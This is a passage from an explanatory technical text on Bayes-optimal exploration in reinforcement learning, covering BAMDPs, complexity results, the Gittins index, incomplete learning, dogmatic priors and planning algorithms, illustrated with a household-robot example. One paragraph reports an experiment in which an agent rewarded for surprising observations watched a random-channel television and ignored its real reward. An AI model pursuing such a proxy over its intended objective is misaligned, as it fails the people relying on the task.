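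The number of plans grows very fast with the number of steps. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Exact algorithms limit this number by discarding plans that are never best. With an infinite horizon, the value function is still convex but may need infinitely many pieces. Finitely many pieces can still approximate it as closely as one likes.

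### Continuous parameters

An unknown probability can take infinitely many values, so α(θ) becomes a function instead of a list. Poupart and colleagues proved that when θ consists of unknown transition probabilities, this function is a polynomial. This is because the probability of a sequence of events is a product of transition probabilities, and a plan's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by these products. Each further step of planning multiplies each product by one more probability.

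The household robot example already included one of these polynomials. For an owner with thank-you probability p, the robot's best policy for four evenings had an expected total of 1.8 + 0.4p − 0.2p² + 2p³, while washing the dishes every evening gives a constant 2.4. The polynomial isn't linear in p, but its average is linear in the belief because it depends only on the averages of p, p² and p³. Under a flat belief, these averages are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the policy is worth 2.433. Under Beta(1, 2), they are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10, so the policy is worth 2.1, which is less than washing the dishes every evening.

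The number of terms in these polynomials can grow exponentially with the horizon. Poupart and colleagues therefore designed BEETLE, an approximate algorithm that samples beliefs the agent might reach and improves the value function only at those. After each step, it replaces the new polynomial with a weighted sum of a fixed set of functions. The sampled beliefs can serve as these functions, because a Dirichlet density is a product of powers of the unknown probabilities. All this happens before the agent starts acting. While acting, the agent only has to update counts and look up an action, which took less than 0.3 seconds in their experiments.

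They tested BEETLE on two problems. In the first, an agent moves along a chain of five states. One action advances towards a reward of 10 at the far end, the other returns to the start for a reward of 2, and one time in five the chosen action has the opposite effect. In the second, a system decides when to prompt a person with a cognitive disability who is washing their hands. The table compares BEETLE's average total reward over 1,000 steps with that of certainty equivalence, which acts optimally for the mean model.

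| Problem | Unknown parameters | True model known | BEETLE | Certainty equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 3677 | 3650 | 3642 |
| Chain | 2 | 3677 | 3648 | 3257 |
| Chain | 40 | 3677 | 1754 | 3078 |
| Handwashing | 4 | 1153 | 1146 | 1133 |
| Handwashing | 8 | 1153 | 1082 | 991 |
| Handwashing | 270 | 1083 | 385 | 297 |

BEETLE came close to the known-model score when few parameters were unknown. With two slip probabilities to learn, one for each action, it clearly beat certainty equivalence. With nothing known about the chain's dynamics, it did much worse than certainty equivalence, because a policy prepared in advance had to suit too many possible models. A prior centred on the true model helped, but unevenly. As the prior grew stronger, BEETLE's score on the 40-parameter chain went from 1754 to 3453, then 2034, then 3656. A vague prior doesn't cause this problem for the Bayes-optimal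 policy, so these losses come from the approximation.

BEETLE can handle unknown rewards if the reward takes finitely many values, by treating the probability of each value as another unknown. For a continuous reward, Poupart and colleagues suggest dividing the range into small enough steps.

### How hard the problem is

A problem is in the class PSPACE if a computer can solve it using memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long the computation takes. The hardest problems in this class, called PSPACE-complete, are at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them.

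Ordinary MDPs were already known to be solvable in polynomial time in 1987, when Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete. Their result is about deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected return when the horizon is no longer than the problem's description. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues note in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (2026) that, as far as they know, the complexity is still unknown when a short description can specify a very long horizon. For an infinite horizon, no algorithm can compute the exact value of every POMDP.

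These hardness results don't automatically carry over to a hidden θ that never changes, because a special case can be easier than the general problem. But Fern and colleagues proved that hidden-goal MDPs are also PSPACE-complete for short horizons. This holds even when every action has a deterministic outcome, a restriction that makes general POMDPs only NP-complete. Their model still has randomness because the person may act at random.

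Fern and colleagues' proof turns a logic puzzle into an assistance problem. The puzzle is a formula made of clauses, one of which is drawn at random as the hidden goal. The assistant and the person take turns setting variables to true or false, the person by coin flip, and the reward is 1 if the hidden clause ends up true. To be sure of the reward, the assistant needs a strategy that makes every clause true whatever the person does. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. Fern and colleagues call these cases pathological because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

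Chadès and colleagues reached the same classification in a different way. In their hard cases, the agent must identify the true model with a limited number of questions, and the difficulty is in choosing which to ask. So a problem can be hard whether the agent can learn almost nothing or its whole task is to learn.

Brice and colleagues found that the finite-horizon problem is still PSPACE-complete without a prior, when each policy is judged by its worst expected return over a finite list of environments. The optimal policy may then have to randomize, which a Bayes-optimal policy never needs to do. For example, if one possible owner values only clean dishes and another only a sorted desk, an agent with time for one chore in an evening has a worst-case return of 0 whichever chore it picks, but a coin flip gives it an expected return of 1/2 with either owner. Bovy and Probine (2026), in *On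 the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, found that this worst-case problem drops to NP-complete if the agent observes nothing, or if the dynamics and observations are deterministic.

These are all worst-case results, and practical experience is mixed. *Bayes-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discrete Uncertainty Domains* (Brunskill) reports that one can compute the Bayes-optimal policy efficiently in many problems with a finite list of possible worlds. *Fast tracking stationary MOMDPs for adaptive management problems* (Peron, 2017) describes very slow convergence on all but trivial problems of the kind that Chadès and colleagues studied.

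### What the agent gets to observe

A POMDP specifies rewards and observations separately, and its definition doesn't require the agent to see the rewards it earns. Let o stand for whatever the agent observes after an action, including s′, and let b_o be its belief afterwards. The Bellman equation is then

$$V^*(s,b)=\max_a\Big[\sum_\theta b(\theta)R_\theta(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid s,b,a)\,V^*(s',b_o)\Big]$$

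The reward appears in the first term, whatever o contains. The observation model, which gives the probability of each o under each θ, determines how the agent can learn about the reward.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, o includes the reward at every step. In other problems, the agent sees the reward only if it accepts a penalty to measure it, so o contains both r and s′ after a measurement and only s′ otherwise. In a third group, the agent never sees the reward and has to infer it from something else, such as a person's actions. Fern and colleagues' assistant, for example, sees the person's actions but not the goal. The finch model also belongs to this group, because its rewards may depend on which expert is right, but the manager learns only from how the population changes.

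In the last two cases the agent still tries to maximize the true reward, even though it doesn't observe that reward. If a robot sorts the desk and the owner says nothing, the robot's expected return still includes whatever value the owner places on the result.

This example shows how much the observation model matters. With probability 0.8, the owner values clean dishes at 1 and a sorted desk at 0; otherwise the values are reversed. The robot does one chore on each of ten evenings. In the third row of the table, the owner also does one of the two chores every morning, and three times out of four they choose the one they value.

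| What the robot observes | Best expected return |
|---|---|
| The reward, every evening | 9.80 |
| The reward, on evenings when the robot pays 0.5 to see it | 9.30 |
| Never the reward, but the owner's chore each morning | 8.95 |
| Nothing relevant | 8.00 |

A robot that sees the reward washes the dishes on the first evening and knows the answer from then on. If it has to pay to see the reward, it pays once. If it can only watch the owner, it keeps washing the dishes until the owner has sorted the desk at least two more times than they have washed the dishes. The chores and rewards are the same in all four rows.

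The observation model also limits what the agent can ever learn. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011) point out in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning* that if several parameter values explain the data equally well, the agent may be unable to tell which is true, but doesn't need to know in order to predict future observations. When the reward is unseen, the agent may need to know, because every observation can be as likely under one reward function as under another that calls for different actions.

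### When the physical state is hidden too

So far the agent has known s. Ross and colleagues extended the BAMDP to problems where the physical state is also hidden and the agent doesn't know how that state changes or produces observations. They call the result a Bayes-adaptive POMDP.

Suppose the owner is in a good or a bad mood each evening, and the robot can't see which. It also doesn't know how the mood changes from one evening to the next or how often each mood leads to a thank-you. If it could see the mood, it would add 1 to a single count, such as "good mood, thank-you". Since it can't, it doesn't know which count to increase, so it has to keep a separate table of counts for each possible mood. The next evening, each of those tables splits again.

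The counts therefore become part of the hidden state. The robot's belief is a mixture of Dirichlet distributions, with one component for every possible sequence of moods, weighted by that sequence's probability given the evidence. Ross and colleagues show that with |S| physical states, the belief at time t covers at most |S|^(t+1) combinations of state and counts. With two moods, that is up to 2,048 combinations after ten evenings. An unknown reward makes learning harder still, because even a robot that sees its reward can't tell which state's reward estimate to update.

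Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, so Ross and colleagues looked for approximations with known error. Adding 1 to a large count barely changes the probabilities, so capping the counts at a large value gives a finite POMDP whose best policy is nearly optimal. That POMDP is usually still too large to solve in advance, so in practice their agent keeps only a few count tables, such as the most probable ones, and looks only a few steps ahead.

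One test used the Tiger problem, in which an agent faces two doors with a tiger behind one of them and can listen before it opens either. The agent knew every part of the model except how accurate its hearing was. It initially expected to hear correctly 62.5% of the time, but the true figure was 85%. The tiger's position was reset after each door opening, but the counts behind the agent's estimate of its accuracy carried over through 100 episodes, so what it heard in one episode could also improve that estimate for the next.

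## What optimal exploration does, and what it does not guarantee

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only as much as it expects will increase its total reward, given its prior and the time it has left. It may therefore stop exploring while still wrong about which action is best, and never find out.

### What information is worth

The Bellman equation over hyperstates includes the value of learning without showing how large it is. Lidayan and colleagues separate it out. They compare an agent's position with that of an agent in the same physical state that still has its prior b₀:

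$$V^*(s,b)=\underbrace{V^*(s,b_0)}_{\text{opportunity}}+\underbrace{V^*(s,b)-V^*(s,b_0)}_{\text{information}}$$

In their caterpillar example, the weed is worth 21 a bite and crawling to the bush costs 5. The bush is worth 150 a bite with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing. With γ = 0.95, eating the weed for ever is worth 21/0.05 = 420. Going to the bush, taking a bite and returning if there is no food is worth

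$$-5+0.95\Big[0.1\cdot 3000+0.9\big(-4.75+0.9025\cdot 420\big)\Big]\approx 600$$

So the caterpillar should go, although nine trips in ten are wasted.

Suppose it had to decide before leaving what to do after the first bite. Staying at the bush whatever it found would be worth 280, and taking one bite and going home would be worth 365. Both are worse than never leaving the weed. The trip pays only because the caterpillar can choose after tasting, and that ability is worth 600 − 365 = 235. A certainty-equivalent caterpillar leaves this out and stays on the weed. Even if it started on the bush, it would value the first bite at 389 instead of the correct 637, because it plans to go home whatever it tastes. (Lidayan and colleagues print 369, which doesn't match their own formula.)

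The two-part split gives different numbers because it measures the value of information after the agent has received it. An uninformed caterpillar on the bush has a value of 637. If it finds food, its value rises to 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. If it finds none, its value falls to 394, so the information is worth −243, even though it helps the caterpillar choose. The average over both outcomes is about 18, and by the convexity argument it can't be negative. The average is small because the uninformed caterpillar on the bush could learn the same thing by taking one bite.

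An observation can be surprising and still have no value. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a television that flips between random channels. They rewarded a learning agent in a small test world for observations it failed to predict. When this bonus was large enough, the agent watched the television and ignored the real reward.

The value of information also depends on patience. With γ = 0.8, the weed is worth 105 and exploring is worth 100.5, so the caterpillar never leaves. The two values are equal when γ is about 0.815.

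### The Gittins index

Bayes-optimal exploration has a simple form in some bandit problems. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, or arms, each with its own unknown reward distribution. The Gittins index, named after the statistician John Gittins, gives each arm a single number. Imagine a second option that pays a known reward λ every time. The index is the λ at which the agent would be indifferent between taking λ for ever and trying the arm first, with the freedom to switch to λ later. Equivalently, it is the best discounted reward per unit of discounted time that the arm can offer:

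$$G(b)=\max_{\tau\ge 1}\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t r_t\big]}{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{t<\tau}\gamma^t\big]}$$

Here τ is a rule for when to stop, which can depend on the rewards so far.

For the household robot's desk chore, with a flat prior and γ = 0.9, the index is about 0.70. The robot should try the desk whenever the dishes earn less than 0.70, even though the desk's mean reward is 0.5. After one silence the index falls to 0.50, and after one thank-you it rises to 0.80. With γ = 0.99, the starting index would be 0.87.

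Gittins proved that if the arms are independent and the agent discounts rewards over an infinite horizon, always choosing the arm with the highest index is Bayes-optimal. With ten arms and 100 possible beliefs about each, a planner therefore needs to compute only 1,000 indices instead of a value for each of 10²⁰ combinations of beliefs.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, show how the index differs from looking one step ahead. An agent can keep one prize and already has one worth 10. For a cost of 1 each, it can open a box that contains 14 with probability 1/2, or a box that contains 18 with probability 1/5. Either box is otherwise empty. If the agent could open only one, the first would be better, at 11 against 10.6. The index of a box is the prize in hand at which opening it just breaks even:

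$$\tfrac12(14-x)=1\;\Rightarrow\; x=12,\qquad \tfrac15(18-x)=1\;\Rightarrow\; x=13$$

The agent should open the second box first, for an expected 11.4, compared with 11.3 if it starts with the first box. The second box is riskier, but if it fails, the agent can still open the safer one.

The theorem requires that an arm stay unchanged while the agent uses another, and that one arm's rewards give no information about the others. General MDPs break both conditions. Actions change the physical state, which affects what the agent can do next, and an action can be useful only for what it reveals about another. In the example of the old papers, leaving a sheet on the kitchen table as a test gives a reward of −0.1 and no other reward of its own, so its index is −0.1. When there is a 10% chance that the papers matter, throwing them out has an index of 0.4, so a robot that followed the indices would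 throw them out immediately. The best first step is instead the test, which has a value of 0.52 because of what the robot learns from it.

Scully and Terenin accept that the index solves only a limited class of problems exactly. They recommend it as a design principle beyond that class, and report strong results from index-based rules in queueing and in optimizing functions that take substantial resources to evaluate.

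### Stopping before the truth is known

Suppose the robot works with γ = 0.9 and no final evening. Washing the dishes earns a thank-you with probability 0.6, and this owner would give one for a sorted desk with probability 0.8. The robot starts with the desk because the desk's index, 0.70, is above 0.6. With probability 0.2, the owner gives no thank-you on the first evening. The index then falls to 0.50, and the robot washes the dishes every evening after that. It gets an average of 0.2 fewer thank-yous an evening than it would from sorting the desk, and it never sees anything that could correct its belief.

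A more patient robot makes this mistake less often but can still make it. For any γ below 1, a long enough run of silences brings the desk's index below 0.6, and such a run always has some chance of happening. A robot that makes the opposite mistake and overrates the desk will find out, because it keeps sorting the desk.

Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. According to Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, he showed that an optimal policy may never reveal the true demand when the seller chooses from a finite set of prices. They credit McLennan with showing in 1984 that the same can happen when the seller can charge any price in a range.

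An example from Harrison and colleagues shows how a seller gets stuck. The chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both are 0.5 at a price of 1, so sales at that price don't help the seller learn which curve is true. If the seller gives the second curve a probability of 2/3, the expected chance of a sale is 1 − 0.5p, and a price of 1 maximizes expected revenue from the next customer. A seller who considers only that customer will charge 1 forever and earn an average of 0.5 per customer. The best price under the first curve is 0.78, which earns an average of 0.544, and the best price under the second is 1.33, which earns 0.533.

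A seller who does plan ahead could move the price slightly to learn. But near a price of 1, the lost revenue and the value of the information both shrink with the square of the price change. Small experiments therefore yield no more value per unit of lost revenue than moderate ones, and a seller who discounts the future heavily enough does best not to experiment. Aghion, Bolton and colleagues (1991), in *Optimal Learning by Experimentation*, found more generally that local properties such as the smoothness of the payoff function are crucial to whether the agent eventually reaches the true maximum. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, trace incomplete learning in a broad class of bandit problems to the discounting of future rewards.

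However, learning everything may reduce the expected return very little. If the robot retries the desk on evening 100, it gives up at most 0.6 of a thank-you, which is worth less than 0.00002 when discounted to the first evening. It could keep running such tests forever, at longer and longer intervals, and stay extremely close to the Bayes-optimal return. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, proved that some nearly optimal policy always learns any parameter that the data can identify, while other nearly optimal policies end up with very different beliefs. A policy's expected return is therefore weak evidence about whether it will find the truth.

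In *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, Kolter and Ng (2009) proved a related result for algorithms that add an exploration bonus to the estimated reward of little-tried actions. If the bonus after n trials of an action is at most β/nᵖ, with β constant and p greater than 1/2, then there is an MDP in which, with probability above 0.15, the algorithm falls short of the optimum by more than a fixed amount on an unbounded number of steps.

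The error in an average of n observations typically shrinks like 1/√n, so a bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to make up for bad luck. Suppose one action is known to give a reward of 0.70, and another gives 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise. The agent scores the second action by its average reward so far plus a bonus of 1/n. That score is 0 + 1/2 if the first two trials fail, and 1/3 + 1/3 if one of the first three succeeds. Both are below 0.70, so the agent abandons the better action and never returns to it. This happens within three trials in 15.6% of runs.

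The theorem also covers Bayes-optimal exploration. Kolter and Ng show that an agent that always plans H steps ahead can gain at most 2H²/(1+n) from learning more about an action, where n includes the counts in the prior. This bound also shrinks faster than 1/√n. They add that the loss is small even in the extreme cases that the proof uses. It is also small here, at 0.05 per step.

### How long uncertainty can last

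*Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (Arumugam and Singh, 2022) proposes a measure of how long an agent can remain uncertain. It assumes a finite list of candidate MDPs that includes the true one. A policy's information horizon is the first step at which an agent following it is sure to know the true MDP, whatever it has observed. The information horizon of the BAMDP, I, is the largest information horizon of any policy.

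After step I, only an ordinary MDP remains. A planner can solve each candidate MDP separately and plan over beliefs for the first I steps only. With |S| physical states, |X| hyperstates (after rounding beliefs to a finite grid) and H steps in all, this replaces a cost proportional to |X|H with one proportional to

$$|X|\,I+|S|\,(H-I)$$

With 10 physical states, 10,000 hyperstates, 1,000 steps and an information horizon of 10, the cost falls by a factor of about 90.

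By this definition, the information horizon is finite only if the agent learns the truth whatever it does, which excludes problems where it has to choose whether to explore. The caterpillar would learn everything from a single bite of the bush, but its horizon is infinite because one available policy is to stay on the weed. Noisy evidence such as thank-yous usually makes the horizon infinite too, since beliefs approach certainty without reaching it.

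Arumugam and Singh say that taking the worst case over all policies may be too strict, and suggest considering fewer policies. They also merge similar beliefs, which can make the horizon finite but introduces some error. Their bound on that error is loose. In a ten-step problem with rewards of at most 1, the bound guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if each belief is replaced with one within about 0.00003 of it.

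### Three standards for a learner

Even the Bayes-optimal policy can miss the best action forever, so one might prefer a different definition of good learning. The two main alternatives both judge the agent in the true MDP instead of averaging over a prior.

One is the PAC-MDP standard, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's policy at time t must satisfy

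$$V_\theta^{\pi_t}(s_t)\ge V_\theta^*(s_t)-\varepsilon$$

on all but a limited number of steps. That number may grow only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, the horizon, 1/ε and 1/δ. *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (2012) describes this as counting the steps on which an algorithm is not near-optimal. Algorithms usually meet the standard through optimism, by assuming that any action they haven't tried often enough is very good.

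The other is low regret. Regret is the total reward the agent loses over T steps compared with an agent that knows θ from the start. A good learner's regret grows much more slowly than T, so its average loss per step goes to zero.

The Bayes-optimal robot, which gave up on the desk after one silence, fails both of these standards. It makes the same error on every later evening, and its regret grows by 0.2 each time. A robot that retried the desk at widening intervals could meet both standards, but its expected discounted return before the first evening, averaged over the owners it might have had, was lower.

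The argument for the Bayesian standard is that it weighs the reward lost while learning against the time left to use the result, and that it uses whatever the designer knows. PAC-MDP guarantees do neither, and they can be too weak to matter in practice. Kolter and Ng put the usual bound on the number of bad steps at about |S|²|A|H⁶/ε³. For the five-state chain used to test BEETLE, with a horizon of 6 and ε = 0.1, this comes to 2.3 billion steps, leaving out constants and logarithms. Their own bound, which compares the agent with the Bayes-optimal policy, comes to 47 million. In their 5,000-step experiment on the chain, their greedier algorithm collected more reward than a PAC-MDP algorithm, although they caution that the problem is extremely small. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) also criticises the theory for promising near-optimality only after long exploration, when practical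 uses need satisfactory behaviour soon.

An advantage of PAC-MDP is that its guarantee holds in the true MDP even without a trustworthy prior. It also requires the agent to keep exploring until it has found a nearly optimal policy. But it counts slight and disastrous errors equally and allows them at any time.

Regret accounts for the size of each loss, and a regret bound, like a PAC-MDP guarantee, can hold for every θ. Harrison and colleagues modified the short-sighted pricing policy to avoid uninformative prices, and proved that its expected loss relative to a seller who knows the true demand curve stays below a constant however many customers arrive. The modified policy did so well in their simulations that they saw no practical point in pursuing the exact optimum. However, their seller had only two demand curves to tell apart, and no price did lasting damage.

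A clairvoyant is also a benchmark that no real learner can match. Lidayan and colleagues instead measure the shortfall from the Bayes-optimal policy, and show that it equals the expected discounted sum of the value lost at each choice. A Bayes-optimal learner therefore has zero shortfall, even if it never finds the best action. Low regret against the clairvoyant is the more useful standard for a long task with reversible mistakes and little prior knowledge, while the Bayesian standard is better for a short task or one where good prior knowledge is available.

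### Priors that prevent exploration

The Bayesian standard depends on the prior, and a bad prior can do lasting harm even if it gives the true environment positive probability. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved this for AIXI, a theoretical Bayesian agent whose prior covers every computable environment. For any computable policy π, they construct a "dogmatic prior" that assigns high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates.

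Rewards and values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small positive number. The construction gives the punishing environment probability 1/(1+ε) and the original mixture of environments the rest. Both predict the same observations while the agent follows π, so the agent's probabilities for the two don't change. The expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1+ε), because the agent then earns nothing in the punishing environment and at most 1 otherwise. The agent therefore never deviates as long as the expected value of following π stays above ε.

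Even a moderate prior can permanently stop the robot from exploring. Suppose the household robot believes with probability q that if it ever touches the desk, the owner will never thank it again, and that otherwise a sorted desk earns a thank-you every evening. Trying the desk is then worth at most 1 − q per evening, while washing the dishes is worth 0.6. Washing dishes never changes q, so any q above 0.4 keeps the robot away from the desk forever.

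*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that even in simple problems, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI stay with any bandit arm that has a nonzero expected reward, or repeat any loop with a nonzero expected reward in an MDP. Leike and Hutter suggest extra exploration or optimism as remedies. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions posterior sampling, which acts on one model drawn from the belief at a time.

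### Irreversible mistakes

These remedies assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes, but sometimes the punishment it fears is real. A trap is a state from which the agent can't return to a good one, and an agent that forces itself to try everything will enter any trap it can reach.

Suppose a new polish would raise the robot's thank-yous from 0.6 to 0.8 an evening if it is safe, but with probability q it will ruin the table and the owner will never thank the robot again. Trying the polish is worthwhile only if 0.8(1 − q) > 0.6, so q has to be below 1/4. The discount factor makes no difference, because a mistake would eliminate all future reward, and a more patient agent therefore has more to lose as well as more to gain. The caterpillar, by contrast, needed only enough patience to justify its trip, because a wasted trip would lose it only a limited amount of reward.

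In some problems with traps, no learner can guarantee success. Suppose the robot has to use one of two identical-looking bottles, one of which contains the polish that ruins tables. If it picks the left bottle with probability x, it fails with probability x when the left bottle is the bad one and 1 − x when the right one is. At least one of these probabilities is 1/2 or more, whatever x is.

The three standards treat this differently. The PAC-MDP condition compares the agent's policy with the best policy from its current state. Once the table is ruined, no policy earns anything, so the robot counts as optimal from then on and has made one error. Kolter and Ng note that this formulation avoids assumptions about whether the agent can return to earlier states. Regret compares the robot with a clairvoyant, who would have picked the right bottle, so it grows on every later evening. Low-regret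 guarantees therefore have to assume there are no traps. The Bayesian standard needs no such assumption, but whether the agent is suitably cautious depends on how accurate its value for q is.

### Does the prior encode real knowledge?

Defenders of the Bayesian standard can reply that a prior is supposed to describe the world accurately. Lidayan and colleagues treat it as the distribution of problems the agent will actually face. If half of owners punished robots for touching the desk, leaving the desk alone would be right. Leike and Hutter built their priors to cause trouble, starting from universal priors, which people use when they have no specific knowledge.

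This reply works if the prior is accurate. The earlier example of the robot with ten evenings, no discounting and dishes worth 0.6 can show what happens when the prior is somewhat wrong. Suppose owners' true probabilities of thanking the robot for the desk are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the designer gives the robot a different prior. The table shows the expected number of thank-yous, averaged over the real owners.

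| Robot's prior for the desk | Prior mean | Expected thank-yous |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), correct | 0.50 | 6.37 |
| Beta(3, 1), too optimistic | 0.75 | 6.19 |
| Beta(1, 3), too pessimistic | 0.25 | 6.00 |

The optimistic robot sorts the desk for too long when the owner doesn't care, but it notices the owner's silence and eventually stops. It still gets half the benefit of exploring. The pessimistic robot never tries the desk, so it gets none of the benefit and no evidence that its prior was wrong. With many more evenings it would try the desk, because its prior is weak enough to leave some chance of a large gain.

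Kolter and Ng varied the prior of their own algorithm on the five-state chain. A very weak prior did little harm, but a strong, inaccurate one hurt performance because it gave the agent a poor model and shrank its exploration bonus. So a modest prior is usually safe if the agent's ordinary behaviour produces evidence that corrects it. But the agent gets no such evidence about actions it avoids. Similarly, Leike and Hutter show that AIXI learns to predict the value of what it does, but generally not of the alternatives.

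## Planning with an explicit belief

To solve a BAMDP exactly, a planner has to evaluate every hyperstate the agent might reach. If every action can lead to any of |S| states, an agent that follows one fixed policy can be in up to |S|^t hyperstates after t steps, because each possible next state leaves it with a different belief. With ten states, there can be up to a million hyperstates after six steps, and the planner also has to compare policies.

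Practical planners still update the belief by Bayes' rule after every real step. They save computation by simplifying their predictions of how the belief will change, and they differ in how much of that future learning they plan for.

### Ignoring future learning

The simplest approach is the mean-model planner, which applies certainty equivalence to a whole MDP. It holds the belief fixed within each plan, so it assigns no value to what an action might reveal. This is why the household robot that acted on its best guess never tried the desk.

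In posterior sampling, the agent draws one θ at random from its belief instead of averaging over the belief. It solves the MDP for that θ and follows the resulting policy for a while before drawing again. William Thompson proposed the idea for bandit problems in 1933, and Malcolm Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000.

The randomness makes the agent explore. If the robot's belief about the desk is flat, it has a 0.4 probability of drawing a p above 0.6 and trying the desk on the first evening. That probability rises to 0.64 after one thank-you and falls to 0.16 after one silence. It doesn't depend on the time left, so the robot is as likely to try an untested desk on the last evening, when it can't use the result, as on the first. In the four-evening problem solved earlier, a robot that draws a new p each evening gets 2.325 thank-yous on average, compared with 2.400 if it never touches the desk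 and 2.433 if it acts optimally.

Posterior sampling also never takes an action whose only benefit is information. In the example of the old papers, there is a 10% chance that they matter to the owner. The robot draws "rubbish" nine times in ten and throws them out. Otherwise it draws "they matter" and keeps them. Either way it acts as if it were sure, so it has no reason to give up 0.1 of reward to leave a sheet on the kitchen table as a test. If it keeps the same draw for both evenings, its expected return is 0.36, compared with 0.40 for the mean-model planner and 0.52 for testing first.

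### Looking one step ahead

Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, give each action credit for what the agent could learn about it. Their planner draws several models from the belief and solves each one, so that every action has a range of possible values. Let q_a be the value of action a in the true model, a₁ the action with the highest average value and a₂ the runner-up. The expected gain from learning q_a exactly is

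$$\mathrm{VPI}(a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;q_a-\mathbb E[q_{a_1}])\big] & \text{if } a\neq a_1\\[4pt]\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\;\mathbb E[q_{a_2}]-q_{a_1})\big] & \text{if } a=a_1\end{cases}$$

where VPI stands for "value of perfect information". Learning about an action that looks inferior helps only if it turns out to beat the favourite, and learning about the favourite helps only if it turns out to be worse than the runner-up. The agent takes the action with the highest E[q_a] + VPI(a).

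They tested this on two mazes, with 18 and 56 states, in which an agent collects flags and loses 10 if it enters a trap. On the smaller maze, their agents beat a standard method that keeps a single estimated model, except when they drew very few models. The agents entered the trap a few times and then avoided it because it was probably bad, even though they were still uncertain about its value. On the larger maze, the best version drew and solved fresh models, but it used about ten times as much computation as a version that repaired its old models after each observation.

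A single trial rarely reveals an action's exact value, so VPI is an upper limit on what one step of exploration is worth. The first term, E[q_a], is also a problem because the planner solves each drawn model as if the agent knew it to be true, so the average assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. With two evenings left, this assumption makes waiting tonight worth 0.9 for the old papers, because the robot would do the right thing tomorrow in either model. Testing is worth 0.8, because the test itself reduces the reward by 0.1. Waiting still ranks higher after VPI is added, so the robot waits, learns nothing, and throws the papers out on the second evening for an expected 0.40. Dearden and colleagues described the true value of information over many steps as the most challenging problem they left open.

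### Exploration bonuses

The algorithm that Kolter and Ng analysed, Bayesian Exploration Bonus (BEB), plans with the mean model but adds an extra reward for unfamiliar actions. With a known reward function and unknown dynamics, it acts on the value function

$$\tilde V_H(s,b)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\frac{\beta}{1+n_b(s,a)}+\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'\mid s,b,a)\,\tilde V_{H-1}(s',b)\Big]$$

H is the planning horizon in steps, β sets the size of the bonus, and n_b(s, a) is the sum of the Dirichlet counts for that state and action, including the prior counts. Because the same b appears on both sides, the equation describes an ordinary MDP, which value iteration can solve.

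The bonus has this form because one more observation changes the predicted probabilities by at most 2/(1+n) in total. In the earlier tray example, getting stuck on the rug changed them by 0.3, within the limit of 0.4. If rewards are at most 1 and β = 2H², the bonus equals the earlier upper limit on what the agent could gain by learning. BEB's estimates are then never below the Bayes-optimal value, and the overestimate shrinks as the counts grow.

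It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, BEB's policy is within ε of the Bayes-optimal value on all but

$$O\!\left(\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}\right)$$

steps. For the proof, the agent also has to stop updating its belief about a state and action once their count passes 4H³/ε.

The β in this guarantee can be much too large to use. Suppose the household robot adds β/(1+n) to the desk's mean reward, with a flat prior counting as n = 2, and adds nothing to the dishes because it knows their reward. These are the results over ten evenings:

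| β | What the robot does | Expected thank-yous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never tries the desk | 6.00 |
| 0.6 | Tries the desk, and drops it if the responses are poor | 6.37 |
| 200 (the guarantee's 2H²) | Sorts the desk every evening | 5.00 |

With β = 0.6, the robot comes within 0.001 of the Bayes-optimal return, although its planning ignores how its belief will change. With β = 200, it does worse than if it had never explored. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows far more than ten bad steps. A well-chosen bonus can replace a lot of planning, but the theory doesn't provide a way to choose it.

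### Searching through future beliefs

Forward search accounts for how the belief will change as the agent acts. Starting from the current hyperstate, the planner builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes, updates the belief at each node, and calculates values backwards from the leaves. A complete tree has |A||S| branches at every step, so only shallow trees are practical.

Sparse sampling makes the tree narrower by drawing a fixed number C of next states for each action. Its accuracy doesn't depend on the number of states, but the tree still has (C|A|)^d leaves at depth d. With two actions and five draws, the tree has ten billion leaves at depth ten. In 2005, Wang, Lizotte and colleagues adapted the method to beliefs and expanded promising branches first. Their planner still had to update the belief throughout the tree, which is slow unless the prior is conjugate.

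*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) introduced Bayes-adaptive Monte-Carlo planning (BAMCP), an algorithm that avoids those updates. BAMCP simulates many futures from the current hyperstate and stores the results in a tree whose nodes are histories. Each simulation has five steps.
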